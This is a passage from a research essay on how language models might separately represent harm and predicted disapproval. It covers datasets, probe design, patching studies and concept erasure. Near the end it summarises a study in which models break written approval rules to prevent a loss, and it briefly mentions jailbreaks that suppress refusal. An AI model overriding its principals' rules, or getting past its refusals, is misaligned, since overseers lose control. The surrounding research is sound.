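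In a reply that SPSP also published, defenders of separate moral foundations accuse Gray and colleagues of a bait and switch. They object that the theory sometimes relies on a weak version of its claim, in which harm covers personal, group, institutional and even spiritual damage. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a response to an earlier statement of the theory, Pizarro and Tannenbaum found the theory's simplicity compelling but doubted that it could explain several recent findings about moral judgement.

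A broad definition of harm also causes problems for probing. If harm includes damage to an institution or a soul, somebody will consider nearly every condemned act harmful, and the harm labels will largely match the disapproval labels. On the counterfactual account, an act is harmful only if it actually leaves someone worse off, even when people sincerely believe it has a victim. Conflict cases can therefore exist even if Schein and Gray are right about how people think.

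Their theory does give researchers a reason to distrust harm labels from raters. Suppose a dataset has 250 passages of each of the four kinds, and raters call 38% of the harmless but condemned passages harmful, the share of cases in which Haidt's adults named a possible victim. In the running example's geometry, a difference-in-means probe for harm then points along u + 0.23v instead of u. If the raters call all of those passages harmful, the probe points along u + v, an equal blend of harm and disapproval, even though the passages are balanced.

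A writer can limit this problem by building the harm into the story. If a child has a rash in one version and no injury in the other, the label doesn't depend on anyone's moral outlook. Specifying whose disapproval counts also helps. Schein and Gray's theory concerns the harm that people see in acts they themselves condemn, so a rater who doesn't care about flags could see no victim and still predict that army veterans would object.

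But the veterans might say the country had been hurt, as some adults did in the interviews. A language model trained on the writing of people who object to such acts may have learned to predict the harm they would allege. Alleged harm is distinct from both actual harm and disapproval, and a probe meant to detect actual harm could easily detect alleged harm instead.

### What existing collections contain

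The Moral Foundations Vignettes are 132 one-sentence scenarios that psychologists wrote to study moral judgement. Each begins with "You see" and is 14 to 17 words long. Most describe a violation of one moral foundation, such as care, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Others describe something odd but innocent, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. The psychologists kept a scenario only if at least 60% of raters chose the intended foundation as the main reason it was wrong, and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others. For the odd but innocent scenarios, the intended answer was that nothing was wrong.

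The care scenarios describe harmful acts that raters condemned, many of the loyalty, authority and sanctity scenarios describe condemned acts that do little or no harm, and the innocent scenarios describe acts that are neither harmful nor condemned. On a scale from 0 to 4, average wrongness ranged from 2.0 to 2.8 across the foundations and was 0.2 for the innocent scenarios. No group contains harmful acts that raters did not condemn, so the vignettes can identify both directions only if the effects of harm and disapproval are additive. Raters also had to choose one main reason an act was wrong, so someone who chose purity for urinating in a public pool may still have thought it harmed the swimmers. A researcher would need to collect separate harm ratings before using the vignettes to distinguish harm from disapproval.

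The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of scenarios. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used an expanded set of the vignettes to compute directions in two chat models. Some directions compare one foundation with the others, and some compare it with odd but innocent scenarios. Comparing care with the innocent scenarios changes harm and condemnation together, so it can't separate them. Comparing care with loyalty keeps condemnation roughly constant, so it is more informative about harm. Yu and colleagues interpret the separation between foundations as support for pluralist theories over harm-based ones. However, a model could represent the five subjects separately and still predict that people see a victim in each.

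*'It's not just immoral!'* has milder examples. Its 61 behaviours mostly violate either one moral foundation or one norm of civility, although the researchers accept that a single act may violate several. Rude acts are probably better test items for disapproval without harm than the incest or dead-chicken scenarios, because rudeness is common in ordinary text.

None of these collections shows how often ordinary text separates harm from disapproval. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) offers the most promising large source, a corpus built from 104,000 everyday situations taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They also labelled the rules for moral foundation, how good or bad the act is, how many people would agree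 and how much cultural pressure they felt about the act.

This corpus seems to have no published correlation between harm and disapproval. Forbes and colleagues plot moral judgement, scaled by expected agreement, against cultural pressure. Most rules lie near a line that runs from bad acts people feel pressure to avoid to good acts they feel pressure to perform. Exceptions include morally charged acts left to individual choice and morally neutral acts subject to strong pressure. Forbes and colleagues caution that the plot is an illustration and does not support quantitative claims. Both axes also measure forms of approval, so even a precise correlation between them would be weak evidence about harm.

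The corpus has a Care/Harm label, but it marks the subject of a rule, whether the act prevents suffering or inflicts it. A rule about comforting a friend therefore gets the same label as one about hitting him. The judgement labels don't measure disapproval alone either, since "bad" covers acts that are "frowned upon, rude, unkind". Every rule also begins with somebody's judgement, so the corpus probably omits harms that nobody thinks to judge.

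A researcher could still use the corpus to find subjects for test items by looking for Care/Harm rules that call an act acceptable, then checking by hand whether anyone is worse off. For example, one rule allows a family to cut off contact with a relative who has committed serious crimes. The relative probably suffers, but many people would not blame the family.

Fifty annotators labeled each of 400 of the rules. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) adds the annotators' gender, age and income, which the corpus's creators had not published. Researchers can use these data to make the holder a real group with measured opinions. With 50 people, the margin of error on each rule is up to 14 percentage points, and with 25 it is up to 20, so only large differences between groups would be detectable.

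The stories in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* come closer to what is needed. Participants rated 150 short accounts of everyday events on 13 scales, including separate scales for harm, violation of social norms and moral appropriateness. We could calculate the correlation between harm and disapproval across the stories from these ratings, but it may not hold for ordinary text because researchers chose the stories to fit categories such as lying and compassion. The correlation in ordinary text is still unknown, so the 0.9 in the running example is a guess.

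### One story in four versions

No existing set fills all four cells, so a researcher will have to write new passages. The flag story is a good basis for one because people disagreed sharply about it. Among the Philadelphia adults, half of the poorer group and none of the students wanted the woman stopped or punished.

The researcher first specifies who might disapprove, here Dana's neighbours. The researcher can then vary the disapproval by changing who the neighbours are while keeping the act fixed, and vary the harm by changing what the dye does while keeping the neighbours fixed.

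| | The neighbours would disapprove | The neighbours would not disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is worse off** | Dana cuts up an old flag and cleans the bath with the rags. The dye gives her son a nasty red rash. Her neighbours, who never hear of it, are all retired soldiers. | Dana cuts up an old flag and cleans the bath with the rags. The dye gives her son a nasty red rash. Her neighbours, who never hear of it, are all landscape painters. |
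| **Nobody is worse off** | Dana cuts up an old flag and cleans the bath with the rags. The dye gives the water a nasty red tint. Her neighbours, who never hear of it, are all retired soldiers. | Dana cuts up an old flag and cleans the bath with the rags. The dye gives the water a nasty red tint. Her neighbours, who never hear of it, are all landscape painters. |

All four versions have 33 words. Versions in the same row differ by two words, and versions in the same column differ by three. The word "nasty" appears in all four, so the harmless versions also contain something unpleasant. The neighbours never hear of the act, so their disapproval can't harm Dana. Because this clause appears in every version, a probe can't use it to tell them apart.

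The rash is an accident that Dana had no reason to expect, so the painters could learn about it and still not blame her. The lack of disapproval here doesn't depend on the holder's ignorance, as it did with the lead paint in the nursery. Other stories should give different reasons why a harm isn't condemned, because if every such harm were an accident, a probe could learn to detect accidents. For instance, a new bakery may take half of an old one's customers, and the town may regard this as fair competition.

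With a single story, a probe could still identify disapproval from the word "soldiers" alone. To prevent this, the researcher can write four more versions in which Dana cuts up an old painting instead of a flag, so that the painters object and the soldiers don't. Across all eight versions, each act and each audience goes with disapproval half the time, and only the combination of the two shows whether the neighbours would object. A classifier that adds up a score for each word can get at most three of the four combinations of act and audience right.

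The same device works for harm. Suppose a host unknowingly serves biscuits made with either nuts or eggs to a guest who is allergic to one of the two. The guest falls ill only if the ingredient matches the allergy. If the passage stops before anyone reacts, the model has to infer the harm from the combination of ingredient and allergy, without a word such as "rash" to reveal it.

A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "rash" can't contain anything about the neighbours in the next sentence. The researcher must therefore record a hidden state after the neighbours have appeared. If that state is at the word "soldiers" or "painters", much of it will reflect the word itself. Ending every version with the same short sentence, such as "It was a Tuesday", lets the researcher compare hidden states at identical words.

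*Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a brain-stimulation study of moral judgement, uses closely matched stories that vary the actor's intention and the outcome independently. Each story has one sentence for the setting, one for the actor's belief and action, and one for the consequence. The actor and the victim have the same gender and equally common names, and the stories leave out how they know each other. Every harm is a physical injury caused without physical contact. Such tight control suits versions of the same story, but the kind of harm should vary across stories, or a harm probe might recognise only injuries.

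### Ratings and held-out groups

The researcher must then check that readers understand the passages as intended. One group of raters can judge harm by answering whether anyone is worse off than if Dana had used an ordinary cloth. A separate group can judge what the neighbours would think of her act if they knew what she knew. Neither group should know the purpose of the study or which cell a passage belongs to, and no rater should see two versions of the same story.

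*Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) also used a separate group to rate each property, such as disgust or weirdness, so that nobody's answer about one property could influence their answer about another. Each group had 50 people, and each person rated 12 of the 48 moral scenarios, which gave about a dozen ratings per scenario for each property.

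Asking raters whether they themselves disapprove, and whether the neighbours would claim that someone had been hurt, would help with the problem that Schein and Gray raise. If harm ratings for the red bathwater are higher among raters who dislike what Dana did, their disapproval is probably affecting their harm ratings. The researcher should discard every version of a story if its harm ratings change with the neighbours or its disapproval ratings change with the dye. Removing only the faulty versions would bring back the correlation between harm and disapproval that the design is meant to remove.

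The disapproval label depends on the model's own prediction, so human ratings are not enough. If the model predicts that landscape painters would be outraged about the flag, the version with the painters and the rash is not a conflict case for that model, even if real painters would not be outraged. The researcher should therefore also ask the model how the neighbours would judge Dana, in a separate run from the one that supplies the hidden states. Comparing its answers with ratings from real soldiers and painters shows whether its predictions are accurate.

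The researcher should reserve whole subjects for testing. A probe trained on stories about household objects could be tested on stories about food, work or funerals, so that it can't succeed by memorizing details such as flags and rashes from the training stories. The test stories should also include new audiences for the same reason. If a disapproval probe was trained only on audiences of soldiers and painters, success with monks or nurses is much better evidence that it detects disapproval in general than success with more soldiers.

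Testing a probe on another culture's judgements is informative only where they differ from the judgements used for training. The title of the Iranian study indicates that Iranians and Americans mostly agreed about everyday dilemmas. A probe trained on American disapproval could therefore do well on most Iranian judgements without representing whose disapproval it was. The test set should contain acts that one group condemns and the other accepts, and members of both groups should confirm this. Social Chemistry 101 can't supply these contrasts by itself, because it covers the norms of English-speaking North America.

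Versions of the same story are not independent evidence. Writing 200 stories in four versions each gives 400 conflict cases, two per story, but a probe that fails on one of a story's conflict cases will often fail on the other. If the correlation between the two results is 0.5, the 400 cases provide about as much information as 267 independent ones. Adding new stories therefore helps more than adding versions of existing ones.

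### Shortcuts that remain

Conflict cases, such as a person cleaning a bath with a flag or a village following an invented custom, are often strange. If they are stranger than the other cases, a classifier can learn to detect strangeness. Matching the acts, as in Dana's story, removes most of this difference. Researchers can check for any remaining difference by comparing the probabilities the language model assigns to each version, since odd passages tend to be less probable.

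Many properties can vary along with a moral distinction, as Wasserman and colleagues' results show. Half of their moral scenarios involved harm, such as poisoning or insults, and half involved impurity, such as incest or drinking human blood. An automatic grouping method, given people's ratings of disgust, weirdness, badness for others and several other properties, divided the scenarios into two groups that matched the original split with one mistake. A probe trained to distinguish these harmful acts from the impure ones could rely on any of those properties. Cleaning a bathroom with a flag has a similar problem because it combines disrespect with dirt, and replacing the flag with a painting would still leave the dirt.

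A story works better as a test item if it describes the audience but leaves its reaction unstated. Writing that nobody minded makes the intended label clear to people, but it also lets a probe classify the story by that phrase. The test then no longer requires the model to predict the verdict, because the passage already states it. Even a denial such as "nobody condemned her" contains the word "condemned", which may move the hidden state towards disapproval. If a story does need the phrase "nobody minded", it should appear equally often in every cell, for example in a remark that nobody minded the rain.

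Small edits can also change a story's meaning more than the writer intended. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* altered questionnaire items to name a liberal or a conservative target. The researchers later worried that some altered items had looked odd, and that the loyalty items might have measured how much people liked the group. Their second study used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, partly because more of them still read naturally after the change. The soldiers in Dana's building could likewise make readers think of war, age or discipline as well as respect for the flag. Using many different audiences, each tolerant in some stories and disapproving in others, makes it less likely that one such association will produce the result.

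A probe may also learn the template. If the second sentence always gives the consequence and the third always introduces the neighbours, the probe can learn to read those two sentences and fail on a newspaper report. Some test passages should mention the audience first, spread the information over several paragraphs, or come from real accounts that people have rated in the same way. Before training on the model's hidden states, the researcher can train a classifier on word counts alone and a probe on a network with random weights. If either scores above chance on held-out stories, the wording still reveals the label.

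## What controlled comparisons in language models have found

Rudeness draws disapproval but usually does little harm. If a language model has internal parts that deal only with harm, it should use them to judge cruelty but not bad manners. In a November 2026 study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini tested a related idea by comparing moral judgements with judgements based on other norms.

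### Pairs that differ in one standard

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the model's next word could be responding to any of these three features. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases in which one is better than the other by a single standard.

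| Standard | Shared part of the phrase | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence (one's own interests) | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetics | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
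| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens in every model. Five annotators who didn't know what the researchers expected rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four annotators agreed with the intended labels. Of these, 80 are moral, 107 involve one of the four other norms and 40 are descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs involving other norms.

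The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and half were their instruction-tuned versions. Each model was given every phrase in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both prompts began with two example sentences that called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad. The score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. A model's preference on a pair was the difference between its scores for the better and the worse version.

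### Activation patching

Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads that affect a judgement, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the better phrase and stored every head's output. Then they ran it on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with the stored one, and measured how much the score changed. If the model rates mocking a crying child less harshly after the swap, that head carries some of the information that distinguishes mocking from comforting.

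They repeated this for every head and divided each head's effect (ignoring its sign) by the total for all heads on the same pair. In Llama-3.2-1B, the total on an earlier set of moral pairs averaged 3.5, so a head that moved the score by 0.07 would have a 2% share. A share measures a head's effect only relative to the other heads. The average preference on those pairs was 0.39, far below 3.5, because the effects of single heads don't add up to the effect of all of them together.

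Shares are necessary because raw effects can make almost any head look specialised for morality. The earlier control set used descriptive pairs that ended differently from the moral ones, with prompts such as "The weather in Paris during summer is typically". On raw effects, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B responded significantly more to the moral pairs than to these controls, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When the researchers instead used pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the average effects were nearly equal (a ratio of 1.03), which showed that the apparent specialisation had come from the choice of controls.

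For each model, the researchers picked the ten heads with the strongest moral preference on the earlier set, then tested them on the new pairs. Using new pairs matters because heads chosen and tested on the same examples look more specialised than they are.

### The same heads for every norm

The table compares the share of the total effect that the ten heads accounted for on different kinds of pair, averaged over the 14 models. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal.

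| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs / other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral pairs / descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Other norms / descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Other norms / events that happen to a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Heads chosen for their apparent moral specialisation were therefore just as involved in judgements about manners, caution, taste and evidence. The 97.5% confidence intervals for the first row run from 0.92 to 1.07 with the word and from 0.84 to 0.96 without it. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance that ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 would show too small a difference to call the heads moral, and both intervals lie inside that range. The heads did not strongly favour moral judgements in any single model either. The highest ratio was 1.22 with the word and 1.08 without it.

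The models' preference also depends partly on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, the preference on moral pairs fell by a median of 23% with the cue "morally" and 18% without it. On the other norm pairs it fell slightly more, by 28% and 21%. Doing the same to ten random heads removed only about 1%. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which the researchers had not written, averaging the original ten heads' outputs removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

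The evidence is weaker when the model has to choose between two options labelled A and B. The median loss was again 24% on moral pairs, but the ten heads mattered more than every random set of ten in only 6 of the 14 models. The findings are therefore firmest for judgements that models express in words such as "good" and "wrong". The instruction-tuned models received plain text instead of their usual chat format, so the experiments tested how they complete sentences rather than how they answer users.

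The last row of the table is the most relevant to harm and disapproval. It uses 58 extra pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Losing a raffle leaves a person slightly worse off without giving anyone a reason to disapprove, while avoiding the host at a party invites disapproval and does little harm. Without the cue, the ten heads carried equal shares on the raffle-type pairs and the norm pairs. They therefore seem to carry whatever makes "good" or "bad" the more likely next word, rather than specialising in either harm or disapproval.

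A head could show equal shares for misfortune and misconduct while using a different direction for each, because patching copies the head's whole output. A separate experiment makes this less likely. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states of acceptable and unacceptable versions, once for the moral pairs and once for the other norms. Three quarters of the way through the network, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. The direction for descriptive pairs was nearly as close to them, at 0.62 to 0.88. Adding a shared direction of this kind to the hidden state raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. So models appear to have a single direction for overall goodness that affects what they write, and such a direction could also blend harm with disapproval.

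### SAE features that detect the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features in 14 sparse autoencoders, 13 of which they had trained themselves. They had earlier found 37 to 222 features in each that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, most of these features responded to the cue. They were 70 to 99% as active on neutral prompts ending in the cue, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral ones. When a moral phrase ended in "is" without "morally", their activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its level with the cue.

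Other endings gave results in between. The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence barely activated them, although that prompt was just as explicit about morality. A researcher who read only the prompts that activated these features most would probably have labelled them "moral judgement". The prompts in the original search are enough to explain that mistake without feature hedging, because every moral prompt ended in the same word and most of the neutral ones did not.

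The researchers searched again for features on the new pairs and tested whether more features separated moral pairs from the other norms than separated two halves of the other norms from each other. This was true in 12 of the 14 autoencoders with the cue, but in only 3 without it. Some of the new features responded to words such as "stealing", "torture" and "child", and many to function words and punctuation. The researchers chose features on half of the pairs and removed them on the other half, without the cue. In 4 of the 10 autoencoders they tested, this lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 10% and had less effect on the other norms.

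The models may have better moral features than these autoencoders found. The autoencoders reconstructed each hidden state fairly well, but missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair. With the cue, 13 of the 14 reproduced that change worse than an autoencoder that predicted no change would. Because of these failures, the study bases its causal claims mainly on attention heads.

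### Models can name the standard at stake

The ten heads respond alike to all norms, but the models can tell the norms apart. Given five worked examples and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard on 81 to 92% of prompts, where guessing would score 20%. Even a one-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Without the examples, accuracy was 54 to 76%, so part of the success came from showing the models which labels to use.

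Information that separates moral norms from other norms is present even when the prompt doesn't require it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from an intermediate hidden state what the model would output next if the remaining layers behaved linearly. The prompt ended in "is" and included no standard, but at the best layer, words such as "morality" still distinguished moral pairs from the other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99.

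The lens also gives a direction for the category, pointing from the words for other standards towards the words for morality. Because the direction comes from these words, the researchers couldn't have tuned it to the test pairs. Removing it from the hidden state, or replacing it with the direction of safety words, lowered the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The preference on other norm pairs fell by about half as much or not at all. The models therefore use the category in moral judgement, but only a little. With "morally" in the prompt, the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

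Adding a category direction, the average hidden state for moral phrases minus the average for other norms, gave a different result. It raised the probability that a model would call something a matter of morality by 6 to 39 percentage points. But when the prompt asked for a verdict, it lowered the scores of all kinds of phrases, not just moral ones. The direction apparently includes some general negativity, perhaps because the moral phrases mention more unpleasant things.

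### The same harm to oneself and to others

Moral pairs differ from etiquette pairs in topic as well as in standard, since crying children and party hosts come up in different contexts. To control for topic, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 sets of matched phrases. In 30 of them, the two phrases describe the same situation and differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, one phrase is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral failing, and the other is about not fastening your own, which is mainly imprudent. Three language models, which had agreed with the human annotators on nearly all of the main set, checked these pairs.

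The twins keep harm nearly fixed while changing how much people would condemn the act. Under the definition of harm used here, an injury counts the same whoever suffers it, but most people probably blame a driver more for endangering a child than for endangering himself.

In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the better version was larger when the consequence fell on someone else, and in none was it smaller. When the researchers asked the models what each phrase was a matter of, the models gave moral words more probability for the moral twin than for the other twin in a median of 84% of cases. A classifier trained on the main pairs to tell moral phrases from other norms picked out the moral twin in about 90% of cases, although its training data included no twins.

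Most of the components the study had identified did not make the same distinction. The researchers had found a few hundred neurons (the individual units in a layer) whose removal lowered moral preferences in four Llama models by 5 to 9% and left other preferences nearly unchanged. But on the twins, removing these seemingly moral neurons from Llama-3.2-1B lowered the preference by 5.9% when the danger was to others and by 5.4% when it was to oneself. The neurons apparently respond to situations such as an unfastened seatbelt, regardless of who is in the seat. A component that tracks harm would behave roughly this way, but so would one that tracks the topic of road safety.

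The classifier's success is open to a similar doubt, because it could have learned to detect mentions of another person instead of blame. "Your child's seatbelt" mentions another person and "your own seatbelt" does not, and other people probably appear more often in the moral pairs it learned from. Adding a harmless version of each twin, such as adjusting your child's seatbelt or your own for comfort, would help because it would keep the difference in who is mentioned but remove the danger.

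### Moral foundations and social norms

The study by Yu and colleagues at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. A later version extends it from two chat models to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation except liberty, the researchers computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios, using either the other foundations or a set of social-norm scenarios as the contrast. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

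In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated the posts from the social-norm baseline. Models therefore acquire these distinctions before anyone trains them to behave well. Later training strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction was also reversed in about a third of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that moral posts typically scored below the baseline. That share fell to 4% after instruction tuning.

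The separation is statistically clear but modest. In base models, the average distance between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If the scores are roughly normal, a post about the foundation outscores a baseline text only about 69% of the time even at the largest of these distances. Real posts are harder to classify than vignettes, but 69% doesn't fit well with the paper's description of the directions as "highly separable".

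Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding each direction to the hidden state. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily as expected. Steering with ten SAE features per foundation worked at least as well as the full direction in most of the cases they compared. In one Llama model, separate features for care responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. This suggests that models represent kinds of injury in some detail, though both kinds normally attract sympathy for the victim and blame for whoever caused them.

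The contrast with social norms doesn't hold disapproval constant. Yu and colleagues describe its scenarios as violations of convention, but these are the odd but innocent ones that raters hardly condemned. The etiquette pairs of Liga and colleagues are a better control for disapproval because one version in each pair shows worse manners.

### Readable is not the same as separately used

A model can have separate directions for moral foundations and still use a single set of heads for all norms. In the running example, suppose the model computes how bad an act is by reading its hidden state along u + v, which gives H + D. The nursery with lead paint and the jigsaw puzzle in the pew then both score 1. A probe that reads along u − v gets H − D, which is 1 for the nursery and −1 for the jigsaw, so it distinguishes the two cases perfectly even though the verdict doesn't use that difference. Because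 u + v and u − v are at right angles, a researcher could remove the u − v direction from the hidden state without changing any verdict.

Real models seem close to this arrangement but don't match it exactly, since removing the category direction weakened moral verdicts by a few per cent. A classifier could tell which of the five standards a pair involved with 83% accuracy from what the ten heads write into the hidden state, and with the same accuracy from the output of ten random heads. Information about the standard is widely available in these networks, so finding it in a component is weak evidence of what the component does.

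The steering results don't contradict this, because the two studies measured different kinds of answers. Yu and colleagues used a questionnaire about how much each foundation matters, so steering along a direction that makes care more prominent should raise the scores for care. Such a questionnaire is closer to testing which moral concern an act involves than whether the act is wrong. Liga and colleagues measured the verdict itself. A model could distinguish the foundations when discussing them and still combine them when choosing between "good" and "bad".

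The same may be true of harm and disapproval. If a probe could read each of them accurately in cases where the two conflict, that would show that the model encodes them separately, but a refusal might still depend on their sum.

### Rules, consequences and verdicts

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses four balanced cells, as in Dana's story, but with different properties. Half of the questions ask whether an action is acceptable given a social rule, and half ask whether it is acceptable given its effects on the people involved. The correct verdict is "acceptable" for half of the items of each type. The training set has 180 items per cell, taken from existing collections of moral scenarios.

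In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi trained one probe for question type and another for the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the question-type probe's scores correlated with question type at 0.90 and with the verdict at 0.03. The verdict probe's scores correlated with the verdict at 0.86 and with question type at 0.02. The other two models gave similar results. A balanced design should produce this pattern when a model encodes two properties separately, and the results show that linear probes can isolate the two in moral text.

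It is less clear what the first probe isolated. Nearly all the rule questions shared one template and nearly all the consequence questions shared another, and a classifier that only counted words also separated them perfectly. Shi therefore wrote 32 new items with different phrasing. On these, the word-count classifier fell to 50%, and the probe on hidden states got 59% (19 of 32), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A hand-written list of keywords got 75%, so wording was still the best evidence of a question's type.

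The causal evidence is mixed too. Adding the direction for question type to the hidden state changed the models' verdicts about 2.3 times as much as adding random directions. But removing the directions had no selective effect. On neutral prompts, a model's position along the first direction also didn't predict whether it would reason from rules or from consequences. So Shi claims only that models are sensitive to the style of the question.

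Even a stronger result would not have separated harm from disapproval, because the design varies the subject of the question but does not separately label the act's actual effect on people. The word "acceptable" also expresses approval under both types of question. A model could answer a question about effects by estimating what most people would say about them.

### Judged harmfulness and refusal

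Researchers have had more success separating harmfulness from refusal, which also tend to occur together because chatbots usually refuse the requests they judge harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

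This approach is a good template for studying harm and disapproval because it combines cases where one property is present without the other with interventions that change one at a time. But researchers can observe refusal directly, and jailbreaks provide many harmful requests that models don't refuse. Predicted disapproval, like predicted harm, is an internal estimate, so researchers have to ask the model a further question to elicit it. The "harmfulness" direction may also include the developer's objection, as with the harm probes trained on requests.

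### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies varies harm and predicted disapproval independently. The contrast between morality and etiquette, which resembles Turiel's, can't substitute for doing so, because people disapprove of both kinds of violation. If a model treats them alike, it might be responding to the disapproval they share. If it treats them differently, the cause might be harm, the severity of the disapproval, or the subject matter.

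The pairs that Liga and colleagues used include examples close to three of the four combinations of harm and disapproval. Mocking a child is harmful and condemned, losing a raffle is bad for someone but not condemned, and snubbing a host is condemned but nearly harmless. However, the annotators rated how far each difference was a matter of morality, manners and so on, not whether anyone was worse off or whether a specified group would disapprove. The moral pairs also include violations of honesty, loyalty and consent, some of which may leave nobody worse off.

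The closest thing to a direct conflict comes from a behavioural study, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which uses 264 scenarios written with the help of two language models. In each, a written rule requires the model to get approval before acting, but waiting for approval lets a loss fall on someone who isn't there. The model can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but is too late to prevent the loss. The model gains nothing by breaking the rule.

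Reblitz-Richardson then compared models' choices after reasoning about the stakes with their choices after restating the situation at similar length. Reasoning made OLMo-3-7B-Instruct 7.6 percentage points less likely to make the protective choice and 12.3 points more likely to follow the rule. In an earlier set of scenarios, where following the rule was nearly always also the less harmful option, reasoning had lowered rule-breaking by 7.7 points. Reasoning therefore moved this model towards the rule about equally whether the rule protected people or hurt them.

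The other two models differed in detail. GPT-OSS-20B chose the protective option in 54% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 25% after reasoning. It switched directly between breaking the rule and following it in 44 cases, and in 42 of those it switched to following the rule. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning mostly moved choices from preventing the loss to contacting the approver. The effect was about a seventh as large as in the earlier scenarios, which might mean this model gives some weight to the harm.

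A model that chose mainly by predicted disapproval might behave like OLMo-3 if it expected the rule's author to object. But people don't always disapprove of breaking a written rule. Many would think better of an employee who broke an approval rule to spare a stranger a loss, and when Reblitz-Richardson made the choice himself in ten of the scenarios, he broke the rule in nine. He did not ask the models who would object to each option or examine their hidden states in these scenarios, so their choices could reflect expected disapproval, a habit of following written instructions, or doubt about whether the loss would happen.

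## What erasing one concept shows about the other

To learn whether harm or predicted disapproval affects a model's answers, a researcher can erase one from the hidden states and test the other. After erasing predicted disapproval, the researcher checks whether a newly trained probe can still detect harm and whether harm still changes the answers. The researcher then returns to the unaltered model, erases harm, and repeats the checks for disapproval.

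Suppose a model judges Dana more harshly when the dye gives her son a rash than when it only colours the water. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each possible result after the researcher erases the model's concept of disapproval.

| Can a new probe read harm? | Does harm still change the answers? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model encodes harm separately, and harm affects the answers without going through disapproval. |
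| Yes | No | The model encodes harm separately, but harm affected the answers only through predicted disapproval, for example by making it stronger. |
| No | No | The model uses one direction for both. |
| No | Yes | The model uses harm in a form, or at a layer or token, that the probe misses. |

Erasing harm gives the same table with the two properties swapped. If the answers depend only on harm, erasing disapproval should leave them unchanged, while erasing harm should make the rash irrelevant. If they depend only on disapproval, erasing harm should leave them unchanged. If each property still has its effect when the other is erased, the model uses both.

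These interpretations all depend on the eraser having removed only its target, which is hard to achieve when harm and disapproval are correlated in the data.

### How the erasers work

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, the early erasure method described at the start. Each round takes the weight vector w of a fresh probe for disapproval and multiplies every hidden state by

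P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖².

One round of erasure is often not enough, because a new probe can still predict disapproval from other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender bias. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

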